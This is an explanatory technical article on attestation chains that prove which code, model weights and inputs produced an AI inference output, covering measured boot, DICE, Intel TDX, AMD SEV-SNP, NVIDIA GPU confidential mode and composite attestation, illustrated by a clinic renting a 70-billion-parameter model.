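# Attestation chains for AI computations: proving which code, model and inputs produced an output

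## What an attestation chain has to prove

An attestation chain is a series of linked, digitally signed statements that lets someone check remotely which software a computer ran and on which data. The chain starts from a secret key inside a chip and, if every link holds, ends in a statement about one particular computation. Computer scientists had described the technique for personal computers by 2004. It is used for AI because most people who use a large language model send their text to a machine that they do not own and cannot inspect.

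Take a clinic that rents a language model with 70 billion parameters, the learned numbers (also called weights) that determine how the model answers. A clinician sends in a patient's note and gets back a summary with a list of possible drug interactions. One company supplies the model and another owns the machines. The clinic sees only the text that comes back, and it wants proof of the following claim:

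> Code C, running on genuine hardware with weights W and settings S, produced output y from input x after the clinic issued nonce n.

Here x is the patient's note and C is the program that loads and runs the model. The settings S include the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a provider places before the user's text, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The nonce n is a fresh random number that guards against the reuse of old reports.

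### What the answers alone reveal

Reading a model's answers more carefully will not establish which model produced them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain that large models are expensive to run, so a provider can save money by quietly substituting an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, or a quantized copy, in which each weight takes up fewer bits. They trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit copies, but accuracy stayed between 48 and 52 percent, no better than guessing. Asking the model about itself did not work either, since it gave its parameter count or quantization correctly less than 5 percent of the time.

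Cruder model swaps are easier to detect. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three companies that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. Of 24 reseller endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. These resellers are unregulated, so the results probably do not apply to established cloud companies. Zhang and colleagues also stress that a fingerprint supports a conclusion about a model's identity but does not prove it. Still, a medical user could have paid for a well-known model and received much worse answers than it normally gives, without being told.

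Newer statistical audits of text do better than this. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from TokenRhythm Technologies, needs 200 responses to check whether a provider swaps the model on a tenth of requests. It detected the swap with a probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 test settings. But the result applies to the whole batch, and the clinic is asking about one note. A single response does not reveal an occasional swap.

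### Hashes, signatures, certificates and protected memory

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. NIST, the US standards agency, expects that with the functions it approves, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, or two inputs that give the same output. The weights of the clinic's model might fill 140 gigabytes, but their hash fits in 32 bytes, and changing a single weight changes the hash. When a machine hashes code, configuration or data before using it, engineers call the result a measurement.

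A signer creates a digital signature with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not show that their content is true or who the holder is. Identifying the holder requires a certificate, which is another party's signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given owner.

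*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) describes how to chain certificates on a personal computer. A hardware module holds a private key, and a certification authority certifies the matching public key. The module certifies the BIOS (the first software to run), the BIOS certifies the boot loader, the boot loader certifies the operating system, and the operating system certifies the application. At each step, the lower layer signs the hash of the upper layer's executable file together with the upper layer's public key. Because one signature covers both, anyone who later sees that key knows which software it belongs to. Each layer also has to hide its private key from the layer above. Otherwise a corrupt operating system could use the boot loader's key to sign a certificate saying it is uncorrupted. The chain starts from a root of trust, usually a key and some fixed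 code in a chip, which users have to trust because no lower layer checks it.

A report's signature still verifies after the machine's software changes, so an operator could save a report on Monday, install different software on Tuesday, and present the saved report on Wednesday. To prevent this, the checking party sends the machine a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, which the machine must include in the report it signs. Because nobody could have predicted the nonce, the machine must have signed the report after the nonce was generated.

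So far this shows what software a machine started. It does not stop the machine's owner from reading the patient's note in memory, where it must be readable for the model to work on it. Techniques for computing on encrypted data are too immature for AI at this scale, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The usual remedy is a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a part of the processor that keeps the machine's operator from reading or changing what runs inside. The hardware blocks even the operating system's kernel from the TEE's memory, disables debugging tools such as breakpoints, and can sign a report about the code inside. Server processors can protect a whole virtual machine this way, making it a confidential virtual machine.

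### Who sends what to whom

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published it in January 2023 as an informational document. It defines roles and messages and leaves data formats to other documents. In one of its opening examples, which is close to the clinic's case, a healthcare system refuses to send patient records to a machine not known to be in a good state.

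The rented machine is the attester. It produces evidence, a set of claims about itself, which in this setting takes the form of an attestation report signed with a hardware-protected key. A verifier judges the evidence with the help of two things from outside. Reference values are the measurements to expect from approved code and firmware. An endorsement is a signed statement, typically from the chip's manufacturer, that the device is genuine and that it measures and signs properly. The verifier then issues an attestation result to the relying party, which is the clinic's own software. The exchange runs as follows:

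1. The clinic obtains a nonce from the verifier and passes it to the rented machine.
2. The machine puts the nonce into its evidence, signs the evidence and returns it.
3. The clinic forwards the evidence to the verifier without interpreting it.
4. The verifier follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's key, checks the nonce, compares the measurements with the reference values, and returns a signed result.
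5. The clinic applies its own policy to the result and sends the patient's note, or does not.

Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, after an employer who checks a candidate's claims. In their passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier and then shows the result to any number of relying parties. That suits a busy service, but the result the clinic receives describes the machine as it was when the verifier issued the result. Nonces have a similar limit, because a machine may sign a fresh nonce together with a measurement it took at start-up weeks earlier.

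If the model provider runs the verifier, the clinic gets a signed assurance from the party it wanted to check. RFC 9334 allows one entity to fill several roles, so the clinic can run the verifier itself. If it uses an outside verifier, it can require that verifier to attest to its own software first.

### The links, and what goes wrong without them

An AI service needs more links in its attestation chain than a personal computer did in 2004, because the model's arithmetic runs on separate chips and measuring the program alone does not cover the weights, which are data.

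| Link | What it ties down | What a cheating operator could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor report | A genuine chip started known software inside a TEE | Use an ordinary server and sign invented measurements with a home-made key |
| GPU report | The graphics processor that runs the model is genuine and in its protected mode | Attach a GPU with readable memory and copy the note from there |
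| Source code | The measured program comes from source that outsiders can read | Publish harmless source and run a build that keeps every note |
| Weights, settings and inputs | The program used this model, this system prompt and this note | Serve a smaller model, or alter the prompt |
| Connection | The clinic's encrypted connection ends inside the attested machine | Show a genuine machine's report and send the note to another machine (a relay attack) |
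| Output | This run produced this answer and nothing else wrote it | Pass the check, then answer from a different model |
| Nonce | The machine signed the report after the clinic's request | Replay a report from before a change of software |

*API-TAIL* notes that honest providers also add default system prompts and change sampling settings, usually without documenting it. For the clinic, an undisclosed instruction to keep answers short might cause the model to leave a drug interaction off the list.

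The links hold together because later signatures cover earlier ones. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) writes part of such a chain as formulas. Let h be a hash function, Sign a signature with the attestation key, π the system prompt, and s₁ a signed statement that identifies the model. Then, leaving out the labels that mark each statement's type:

s₂ = Sign(h(x))

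s₃ = Sign(h(π, s₂, s₁, y))

The third signature, s₃, covers the answer y, the prompt, and the two earlier signatures, so an operator who changes the model or the note afterwards invalidates s₃ as well. To support the clinic's claim, the chain must also cover the serving code, the other settings, and the nonce.

A signature over the output does not prove that the attested model produced it. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing TEE-based systems for attesting models record the machine's configuration at the start. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a machine-learning library can replace the weights after the measurement, or redirect requests to another model on the same machine, without changing the report. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026)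 makes the same distinction for small devices, where attestation certifies the installed software but guarantees nothing about what the device computes afterwards. The chain therefore also needs proof of execution, which is evidence that a named operation ran and that nothing else wrote its output.

A provider that advertises "confidential computing", the industry's term for work inside attested TEEs, may therefore have covered one row of the table or all of them. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), from the industry association the Confidential Computing Consortium, describes confidential computing as a set of capabilities whose benefit grows as a customer extends them from the server to the network and the workload.

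### Code identity, correctness, confidentiality and truth

Even with every link in place, the clinic has proved less than it might suppose, because attestation directly establishes only the identity of code. Haldar and colleagues considered this its most serious shortcoming, since users want to know how a program behaves and attestation certifies only which executable is running. A program with a bug still has a valid hash, so users must trust whoever vouches for the program to infer its behavior from its identity.

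An attestation can prove which safety filter ran on a response, but not that the filter judged the response correctly. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets users verify that a named filter ran on an AI agent's response. They tested it by changing a line of the filter's code, a byte of the attestation report, or the response itself, and verification detected all 210 attempts. But the filter they used for unsafe content, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54 percent of the unsafe examples in their tests. A user could therefore hold a valid proof that the filter ran on a response it should have blocked, and Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

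Confidentiality depends on the TEE's isolation and on what the program inside does with the data. Attestation helps indirectly, by letting the clinic verify which program is running. If the approved program writes notes to an outside disk, the notes leak even though the measurement matches. Where decryption happens matters just as much. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the service provider decrypts the user's text before passing it to the TEE, so the provider can read everything even though the model runs in an attested environment. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, therefore asks operators in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* to tie decryption to attestation cryptographically, so that only a machine that passes the check can get the key. The agency adds that confidential computing is not enough by itself to secure an entire system.

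Even a complete attestation chain does not prove that an answer is true. Gemini-2.5-flash got roughly one in six MedQA questions wrong through the official service, and such a chain would have attested to those answers just as well as to the correct ones.

Governance documents also use "attestation" more loosely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness, including paperwork for annual reviews. Someone has to test the model for those properties, because its hash does not show them.

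### Who the adversary is

How much of the chain the clinic needs depends on whom it distrusts. Ordinary encryption of the connection provides most of the protection against an outsider who taps the network. Attestation becomes worthwhile once the outsider has broken into the cloud company's machines, because an intruder there has the same powers as a dishonest cloud operator.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic start from that case and assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machine and the storage. The software inside must therefore defend against more threats. Reshetova and Bilbao explain in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that Linux developers historically worried about hostile user programs and a few external interfaces, but in confidential computing the host itself may also attack. The operator also has physical access to the hardware,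 and physical attacks can extract keys from it. A manufacturer's endorsement may cover every device of a given type, including one on an attacker's workbench, so Birkholz and colleagues suggest trusting only particular devices where physical possession matters.

If the model provider is dishonest, the clinic's data may be exposed even inside a TEE, because the provider may have written the program that runs there and the TEE does not protect the data from that program. The clinic therefore needs source code it can have audited and a way to confirm that the running program was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that if one party controls the build, the others lose their assurance. A provider with secret weights also wants to keep them from both the cloud company and the clinic, so the clinic has to rely on someone else to vouch for which model a hash identifies. With an openly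 published 70-billion-parameter model, the clinic can compute the hash itself, which is a good reason to prefer one.

An attestation chain does not protect against a chip maker that is dishonest or has lost control of its keys. Whoever controls the keys can endorse a fake device as genuine, and adding signatures under the same root does not help. A clinic worried about this needs checks that do not depend on the hardware, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which give mathematical evidence that a computation was correct while keeping the data hidden. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that these proofs still take too much computation to generate for the largest models.

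## Signed reports from the processor

The clinic's rented machine starts in stages, from the firmware through the boot loader and the operating system's kernel to the program that serves the model. A processor's attestation report has to record every stage in a few dozen bytes, and each stage must be unable to erase the record of earlier ones.

### Measured boot

In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and folds the hash into a register, a small storage slot in protected hardware:

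R ← H(R || m)

Here m is the measurement of the next stage, || joins two strings end to end, and R starts at zero. Engineers call this operation extending the register. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, and only a restart returns it to zero.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy hash that multiplies R by 7, adds m, and keeps the last two digits. The example measurements are 12 for the firmware, 45 for the boot loader and 30 for the kernel.

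| What started | R after stage 1 | R after stage 2 | R after stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved software (12, 45, 30) | 12 | 29 | 33 |
| Altered boot loader (12, 46, 30) | 12 | 30 | 40 |
| Boot loader and kernel swapped (12, 30, 45) | 12 | 14 | 43 |

A verifier that expects 33 rejects both of the other machines. The number 40 does not show which stage changed, so machines usually also send a log of the individual measurements. The log needs no signature because the verifier repeats the calculation from it and checks that the result matches the signed register value.

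The altered boot loader could record a false measurement for the kernel, for instance 30, while loading something else. It could not remove its own 46, because the firmware recorded that number before the boot loader got control. Each stage therefore has to hash the next one before running it. The toy hash is insecure because an attacker who picks a kernel that measures 23 brings the register back to 33, since 7 × 30 + 23 = 233. With a proper hash function, nobody can feasibly find such a kernel. The code that takes the first measurement belongs to the root of trust.

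On ordinary computers, the registers are in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), usually a small separate chip with its own signing key. The verifier sends a nonce, and the TPM signs it together with the register values.

### Keys that depend on the code

A TPM signs with the same key whatever software started, and only the signed values differ. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry design that needs very little hardware, makes the key itself depend on the software. The manufacturer puts a unique secret u into each chip. With F as a one-way function, the device then computes one secret per layer of software:

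c₁ = F(u, H(code₁))

c₂ = F(c₁, H(code₂))

Fixed code in the chip computes c₁, blocks access to u until the next restart, and passes c₁ to the first layer. The first layer hashes the second, computes c₂, passes it on, and erases anything the second layer must not be able to read. Each layer also derives a signing key pair from its secret and signs a certificate for the next layer's public key.

If an attacker changes code₁, the device computes a different c₁, and every key after it changes too. The altered device can still sign, but only with keys that no one has certified. A legitimate update also changes the keys, so someone has to certify the new ones. AMD's server processors use a related idea, described below, for firmware versions.

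### Intel TDX

Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) is Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. The cloud company's hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them, still starts and stops the clinic's virtual machine. But it has to go through the TDX module, Intel software that runs in a special processor mode and keeps the hypervisor out of the virtual machine's memory. The hardware records the module's measurement and security version when the module loads, according to Intel's white paper on TDX.

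A signed report comes about in five steps:

1. The hypervisor supplies the virtual machine's initial memory, and the TDX module hashes it into a launch measurement called MRTD. This value is final before the virtual machine runs its first instruction.
2. The virtual machine boots, and its own software extends four run-time registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, with the operation shown above.
3. The virtual machine asks for a local report and supplies report data of its choice, such as a nonce. The processor protects the local report with a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key. Checking it takes the same key, which stays in the processor, so the local report is useless to anyone outside the machine.
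4. The quoting enclave, a small Intel program in a TEE of its own on the same machine, checks that code and signs the contents with its private key. The result is the quote, Intel's name for an attestation report.
5. The provisioning certification key, which belongs to that one processor platform, vouches for the quoting enclave's key. Intel issues the certificate for the provisioning certification key, and that certificate leads up to Intel's root.

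The run-time registers extend the record past launch, but the hardware does not decide what goes into them. Phala, a company that rents out confidential machines, explains its convention in the guide *Attestation Fields*. RTMR0 to RTMR2 cover the operating system's boot chain, and RTMR3 holds a hash of the customer's application settings. Another provider may use RTMR3 differently or leave it at zero, so the clinic has to learn its provider's convention to interpret the values.

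Besides a valid signature, the verifier needs information on the platform's security versions, the identity of the quoting enclave, and lists of revoked certificates, according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*. The cloud company may run the server that stores copies of this material. It cannot forge them, because Intel signs them, but it could serve old copies, so the clinic should check their dates. The software vendor enclaive lists the remaining checks in its documentation: the nonce, the signatures from the certificate down to the quote, and the values of MRTD and the run-time registers.

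### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD's counterpart is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same piece of silicon, starts before the main cores and does the measuring and signing. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that this processor creates a memory encryption key for each virtual machine and never releases it in readable form, so even full control of the hypervisor does not give an operator access to the key.

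The hypervisor hands over the virtual machine's initial memory page by page, and for each page the secure processor updates a launch digest. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, gives the rule in slightly simplified form:

LD ← H(LD || page || metadata)

This is the extend operation again, with SHA-384 as the hash. The metadata include the page's address in the virtual machine, its type and its access permissions. Loading the approved pages at different addresses or in a different order therefore produces a different digest.

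The initial memory arrives unencrypted, so the clinic must not put passwords or keys in it. The clinic can send them after it has checked a report. The virtual machine can request reports at any time, whereas AMD's older SEV technologies allowed attestation only at launch. The request travels to the secure processor over an encrypted channel that the hypervisor can block but not read or alter.

By default, the clinic discovers a wrong image only after it has run. AMD's optional identity block lets the customer sign the expected digest and settings beforehand. The secure processor compares these with what the hypervisor loaded and refuses to start the virtual machine if they differ. Later reports include a hash of the customer's key, so a verifier can accept any image the key holder approved without keeping a list of approved digests. The verifier still has to check that hash, because an operator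 could sign its own block.

SEV-SNP has no counterpart to Intel's run-time registers. A provider can instead record later stages of the boot with a virtual TPM that runs inside the confidential virtual machine, at the highest of four hardware-enforced privilege levels. The operating system's kernel runs at a lower level, so an attacker who takes it over cannot read the virtual TPM's keys.

### One signing key per firmware version

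The secure processor runs firmware, which can contain bugs. On AMD's earlier SEV chips, each processor had one fixed signing key, which did not change with the firmware version listed in the report. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how an attacker could install an old version with a known vulnerability, extract the key, and sign reports listing any version.

SEV-SNP replaces the fixed key with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which depends on both the chip and its firmware version. The dependence comes from a chain of hashes. Security versions run from 0 to 255. Let the chip's secret root seed be s₂₅₅, and let each lower version's seed be the hash of the one above it:

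s₂₅₅ = root seed

sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

The seed for version v is the root seed hashed 255 − v times. Version 11 takes 244 hashes and version 10 takes 245, so s₁₀ = H(s₁₁). When the chip starts with version 10, fixed code computes the chain, locks the root seed and erases every seed above version 10. The firmware gets s₉, from which it can derive the keys of older versions, and a value made from s₁₀, which determines its own signing key.

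To see the direction of the chain in small numbers, let versions stop at 12 and let the toy hash be the last three digits of the square:

| Version | Calculation | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (root) | set at the factory | 237 |
| 11 | 237² = 56,169 | 169 |
| 10 | 169² = 28,561 | 561 |
| 9 | 561² = 314,721 | 721 |

Anyone who holds 561 can square it and get the seed for version 9. Finding the seed for version 11 is harder, because the squares of 081, 169, 331, 419, 581, 669, 831 and 919 all end in 561, and nothing in 561 shows which of the eight is the right one. A computer could try all of them here, but with a real hash function and a long seed the search is infeasible. Anyone who holds the root, 237, can compute every seed in the table. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from AMD's Milan processors, the first with SEV-SNP, and could therefore forge reports for any version.

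A real platform has several version numbers. According to Shen and Qin, Milan chips have separate ones for the boot loader, the SEV firmware and the microcode, which is the updatable code inside the main cores. The result of the boot loader's hash chain becomes the seed for the firmware's chain, and the result of the firmware's chain becomes the seed for the microcode's. Before starting each new chain, the chip puts zeros in front of the seed and hashes it once more, so that a value from one chain cannot be used in another. The final key is specific to one chip and one combination of versions.

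Sources disagree on how far the protection reaches. Asad and colleagues write that knowing one version's VCEK does not help an attacker compute any other version's. That may be true of the finished signing key, but the firmware works with seeds, and AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) states that the VCEK can be computed for any version up to the current one. AMD wants this so that data sealed under old firmware stays readable after an update. An attacker who breaks into version 10 can sign as version 10 or anything older. The chain therefore benefits a clinic only if it sets a minimum version, and requiring version 11 or higher protects it from this attacker.

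The VCEK's public key needs a certificate. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a chain in which the AMD Root Key certifies the AMD SEV Key, which certifies the VCEK. Each product line has one root, and the VCEK certificate contains the chip's identifier and firmware versions. AMD generates this certificate on request, so the company must keep enough information about each chip to derive its public keys.

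Some cloud companies do not want customers to identify individual chips. They can use a different key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, which AMD derives from a seed kept for that company. This key's certificate leaves out the chip's identifier. The clinic still learns that the chip is genuine and which firmware version it reports, but the certificate no longer identifies a particular machine, so the clinic cannot use it to accept only machines in a building it trusts.

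### Checking one report

Suppose the clinic's verifier receives an SEV-SNP report of about one kilobyte. The values here are made up, but the fields are real.

| Field | Value received | Test | What passes if the verifier skips the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | ECDSA signature over the first 672 bytes | It verifies with the VCEK's public key | A report that the operator typed in |
| Certificate chain | VCEK, AMD SEV Key, AMD Root Key | It ends at the verifier's own copy of AMD's root, with nothing revoked | A report signed with a home-made key |
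| Report data | Nonce 7f3a… | It equals the nonce sent | An old report |
| Debug flag | Policy 0x30000, so bit 19 is 0 | Bit 19 must be 0 | A machine whose memory the operator can decrypt |
| Firmware version | Boot loader 4, SEV-SNP firmware 24, microcode 219 | Each number meets the clinic's minimum | A report signed with a key stolen from old firmware |
| Measurement | 9c41…, 48 bytes long | It equals the reference value | Any program at all |

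**Signature.** The hypervisor has a setting that stops the secure processor from signing reports with its chip key, which leaves the signature field filled with zeros. A program that reads the other fields without verifying the signature would accept such a report, and would also accept a forged one with the expected values.

**Certificate chain.** The verifier should keep its own copy of AMD's root certificate. Asad and colleagues point out that if it downloads the root each time, someone who controls the network can supply a fake one. The verifier must also check that the chip identifier and versions in the VCEK certificate match those in the report, because a genuine certificate could belong to another chip.

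**Nonce.** The virtual machine chooses the 64 bytes of report data, and the firmware copies them into the report without interpreting them. The host can also request a report about the virtual machine, but the firmware then fills the report data with zeros and marks the report as requested by the host. The host therefore cannot produce a report containing the clinic's nonce by itself.

**Debug flag.** The policy field holds the rules under which the virtual machine started, one bit for each. The value 0x30000 sets bit 16, which allows two threads to share a core, and bit 17, which must always be 1. If debugging were allowed, the value would be 0xB0000, and the hypervisor could have the secure processor decrypt the virtual machine's memory, including the patient's note. The signature and the measurement would still be valid.

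A report contains four sets of firmware version numbers. The current set describes the firmware now running, the committed set gives the lowest versions the platform can roll back to, the launch set was recorded when the virtual machine started, and the reported set is used to derive the signing key. After an update, an operator may temporarily keep the reported set low to give customers time to fetch new certificates. According to Powell, the reported version never exceeds the committed one, which never exceeds the current one.

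Powell suggests judging known vulnerabilities by the committed version, while Asad and colleagues enforce a minimum on the reported version. The reported version is the safer test because it is the only one of the four that the key depends on. Someone who stole an old version's key could write any number into the other three fields. The launch version is also worth checking, because AMD allows firmware updates while virtual machines are running. If the clinic's machine started on firmware with a serious vulnerability, an attacker may have exploited it before the update.

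A verifier can also compare version numbers incorrectly. AMD packs them into one 64-bit field with the microcode version in the top byte. If a verifier compares the field as a single number, microcode 220 with SEV-SNP firmware 5 passes a minimum of microcode 219 with firmware 24, even though the firmware is badly out of date. The layout also differs between processor generations. The lowest byte holds the boot loader's version on Milan and Genoa chips, but a different component's version on the newer Turin chips.

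**Measurement.** Asad and colleagues name sev-snp-measure as a tool that computes the reference value from the virtual firmware, the kernel, the initial disk image, the kernel's start-up options and the number of virtual processors. Renting a machine with more virtual processors therefore changes the digest even when the software stays the same.

Newer reports also show whether the processor has checked for memory addresses that secretly point to the same place, and which fixes for known vulnerabilities were active at launch and are active now. A cautious clinic can require these details too.

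### What a launch measurement leaves out

The launch digest covers what the hypervisor put into memory before the virtual machine started, typically the virtual firmware, kernel, initial disk image, start-up options and the processor's initial state. It does not cover file systems that the machine mounts later or code that it downloads. The machine normally loads the clinic's 140 gigabytes of weights from a disk after boot, so the digest is the same whether they belong to the 70-billion-parameter model or a smaller one. To cover the weights, measured software inside the virtual machine has to hash them and put the result into a run-time register or the report data.

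AMD leaves some of the initial memory out of the digest. One page holds fresh random keys for communicating with the secure processor. If the digest included these keys, it would change at every launch and nobody could compute a reference value. The digest therefore records the page's location but not its contents.

Some report fields come from the host. The hypervisor can supply 32 bytes at launch, and the secure processor signs them with the rest of the report. The signature shows only that the host supplied these bytes, so the verifier should ignore them unless it has an expected value to compare them with.

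A virtual machine may also have a migration agent, a second confidential virtual machine that can move the first one to other hardware. The agent receives the first machine's state, including its keys, and decides where it may be moved. AMD counts the agent as part of the trusted computing base and tells verifiers to check its report as well. A clinic that does not want its notes moved to other hardware can reject any report that names a migration agent. The launch digest also does not cover changes made after launch, so proof of execution must cover them.

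### TPM, small enclave or confidential virtual machine

The clinic's provider can use three kinds of hardware support, which differ in how much software the clinic has to trust and how much work the provider has to do.

A TPM is the easiest option to adopt, since existing programs run unchanged on a machine that measures its boot. But it records only which software started and does not encrypt memory. The clinic has to trust the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and every administrator who can log in. That is too much trust to require for processing a patient's note on someone else's server.

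At the other extreme, Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect only part of a single program, called an enclave, and keep even the operating system out. The trusted computing base can shrink to the processor and a few thousand lines of code, which one team can audit. But developers have to split or rewrite their programs, or add a compatibility layer that makes the trusted part large again. SGX suits small tasks that rarely change, and Intel uses it for the quoting enclave in TDX.

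A confidential virtual machine runs existing software with few changes. AMD (2020) puts the necessary support in the operating system, so applications need none of their own. Everything inside the virtual machine is part of the trusted computing base, including a full Linux kernel, the drivers, the machine-learning libraries and the program that serves the model. A bug in any of them could expose the note. The trusted computing base excludes the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the cloud company's management tools, but the clinic must still trust that company not to physically attack the hardware.

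For a 70-billion-parameter model, the confidential virtual machine is the realistic choice, because the serving software is large, changes often and needs a graphics driver. The provider can still remove remote login, unused drivers and every service the model does not need, which leaves the clinic less to trust and an auditor less code to read.

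## Adding the GPU to the chain

A processor's attestation report covers the processor and the memory it encrypts for the confidential virtual machine. The clinic's model does its arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), a separate device attached through PCIe, the standard connection for add-in cards. If the operator swapped that GPU for one whose memory they could read, the launch measurement in the processor's report would stay the same.

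Disks and network cards are easier to secure than GPUs because they only carry data, so the virtual machine can encrypt the patient's note before handing it over. A GPU has to compute on the note, so the note must be readable in the GPU's memory. On an ordinary GPU, the host's administrators can read that memory through address windows on the bus.

NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and kept it in the later Blackwell generation. The company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), outlines the design, but much of the firmware is closed. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University worked out many of the details in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025).

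### From a fused key to a signed report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private identity key into fuses on each GPU and certifies the matching public key. Only a security controller inside the GPU can read the private key.

When the GPU starts, its controllers boot in sequence, and none runs firmware without a valid NVIDIA signature. The Foundation Security Processor boots first. Its boot code checks its firmware, and on some boards a separate chip checks it too. The GPU System Processor, which manages the card, boots next. The driver in the virtual machine supplies this controller's firmware through unprotected memory, so the Foundation Security Processor verifies the signature before letting it run. The Secure Processor, which verifies and decrypts incoming data, boots last. This process, called secure boot, blocks unsigned firmware. But NVIDIA's signature does not show that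 a version is current, so a verifier still needs measurements from measured boot, which records what ran without blocking it.

The driver and the GPU then open an encrypted session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. A Diffie-Hellman exchange gives them a shared secret that an eavesdropper can't compute. From this secret they derive 44 keys on an H100: six for the GPU System Processor, six for the Secure Processor, and 32 for the eight copy engines that move bulk data. Each copy engine has four keys because user programs and the kernel use separate keys in each direction.

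The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts the note and puts it in a shared staging buffer. A copy engine then fetches the note and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory. Both ends count the messages, so decryption fails if an attacker replays an old one. A firewall in the GPU blocks the address windows that the host could use to read the protected region.

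Gu and colleagues describe the attestation check that follows:

1. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. The verifier replaces the root with its own copy, in case someone has compromised the driver.
2. The verifier checks the signatures up to the root and asks NVIDIA's online revocation service about the certificates.
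3. The GPU signs a report with its attestation key. It derives this key from a fused secret and its firmware measurements, much as a DICE device does.
4. The verifier checks the signature and reads the report's 64 measurement records. Each contains the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A further block identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.
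5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for that driver and VBIOS, checks their signatures and certificates, and compares them with the records. A single mismatch means failure.

If every check succeeds, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state, and only then can programs run on it.

The term "driver" in these reference values is misleading. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that attestation still passed after modifying and loading the driver's kernel module. According to a reply, the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver itself. Because the driver holds the session keys, a modified one could leak the note even though the GPU's report is valid. The clinic therefore has to ensure that the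 processor-side measurements cover the driver, for instance as part of a measured disk image.

### Binding two genuine reports

Intel (2026) calls GPU-only attestation incomplete and recommends composite attestation, which checks reports from several devices together. Its verification service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the processor's quote, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for checking, and returns both results in one signed token.

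A valid processor report and a valid GPU report do not show that the two devices work together. Suppose an operator runs the clinic's virtual machine on machine A, with a GPU whose data the operator can read, and keeps a genuine confidential GPU in machine B. The operator could combine A's processor report with B's GPU report. Researchers have got a verifier to accept another machine's GPU report. Intel's design also allows the GPU to be in a remote server, so the combined token alone does not prove that the devices share a machine.

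Sending both devices the same nonce does not solve this, because A can pass the nonce on to B. A better method is to have the virtual machine put a hash of the GPU's report into its own report data, with n as the nonce:

report data = H(n || GPU report)

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that nests the GPU's report in the processor's quote, so the processor's signature covers both reports. The system repeats the attestation about every 72 minutes rather than relying only on evidence from start-up.

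But the virtual machine's software sets the report data. If the software accepts a GPU report from anywhere, the operator can supply one from machine B. The software must therefore load the model only after confirming that the GPU that signed the report is at the other end of the encrypted session that will carry the note. The clinic can rely on this check only if the processor's report covers the software that performs it.

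Engineers at Microsoft and NVIDIA have proposed a signed record for a whole server in *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. They write that a verifier currently has to collect a separate response from each device and work out how the server fits together. In their design, a lead attester, such as the server's root-of-trust chip, signs its own measurements together with a hash of each device's evidence, all under one nonce. The verifier still checks each device's own signature.

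Under the draft, untrusted software collects the evidence and could omit a device or mislabel it, so the verifier needs a trusted list of what the server should contain. Sun and colleagues state that their format does not prove which physical slot a device occupies or prevent relaying over the bus. Attestation by tenants such as the clinic is outside the draft's scope.

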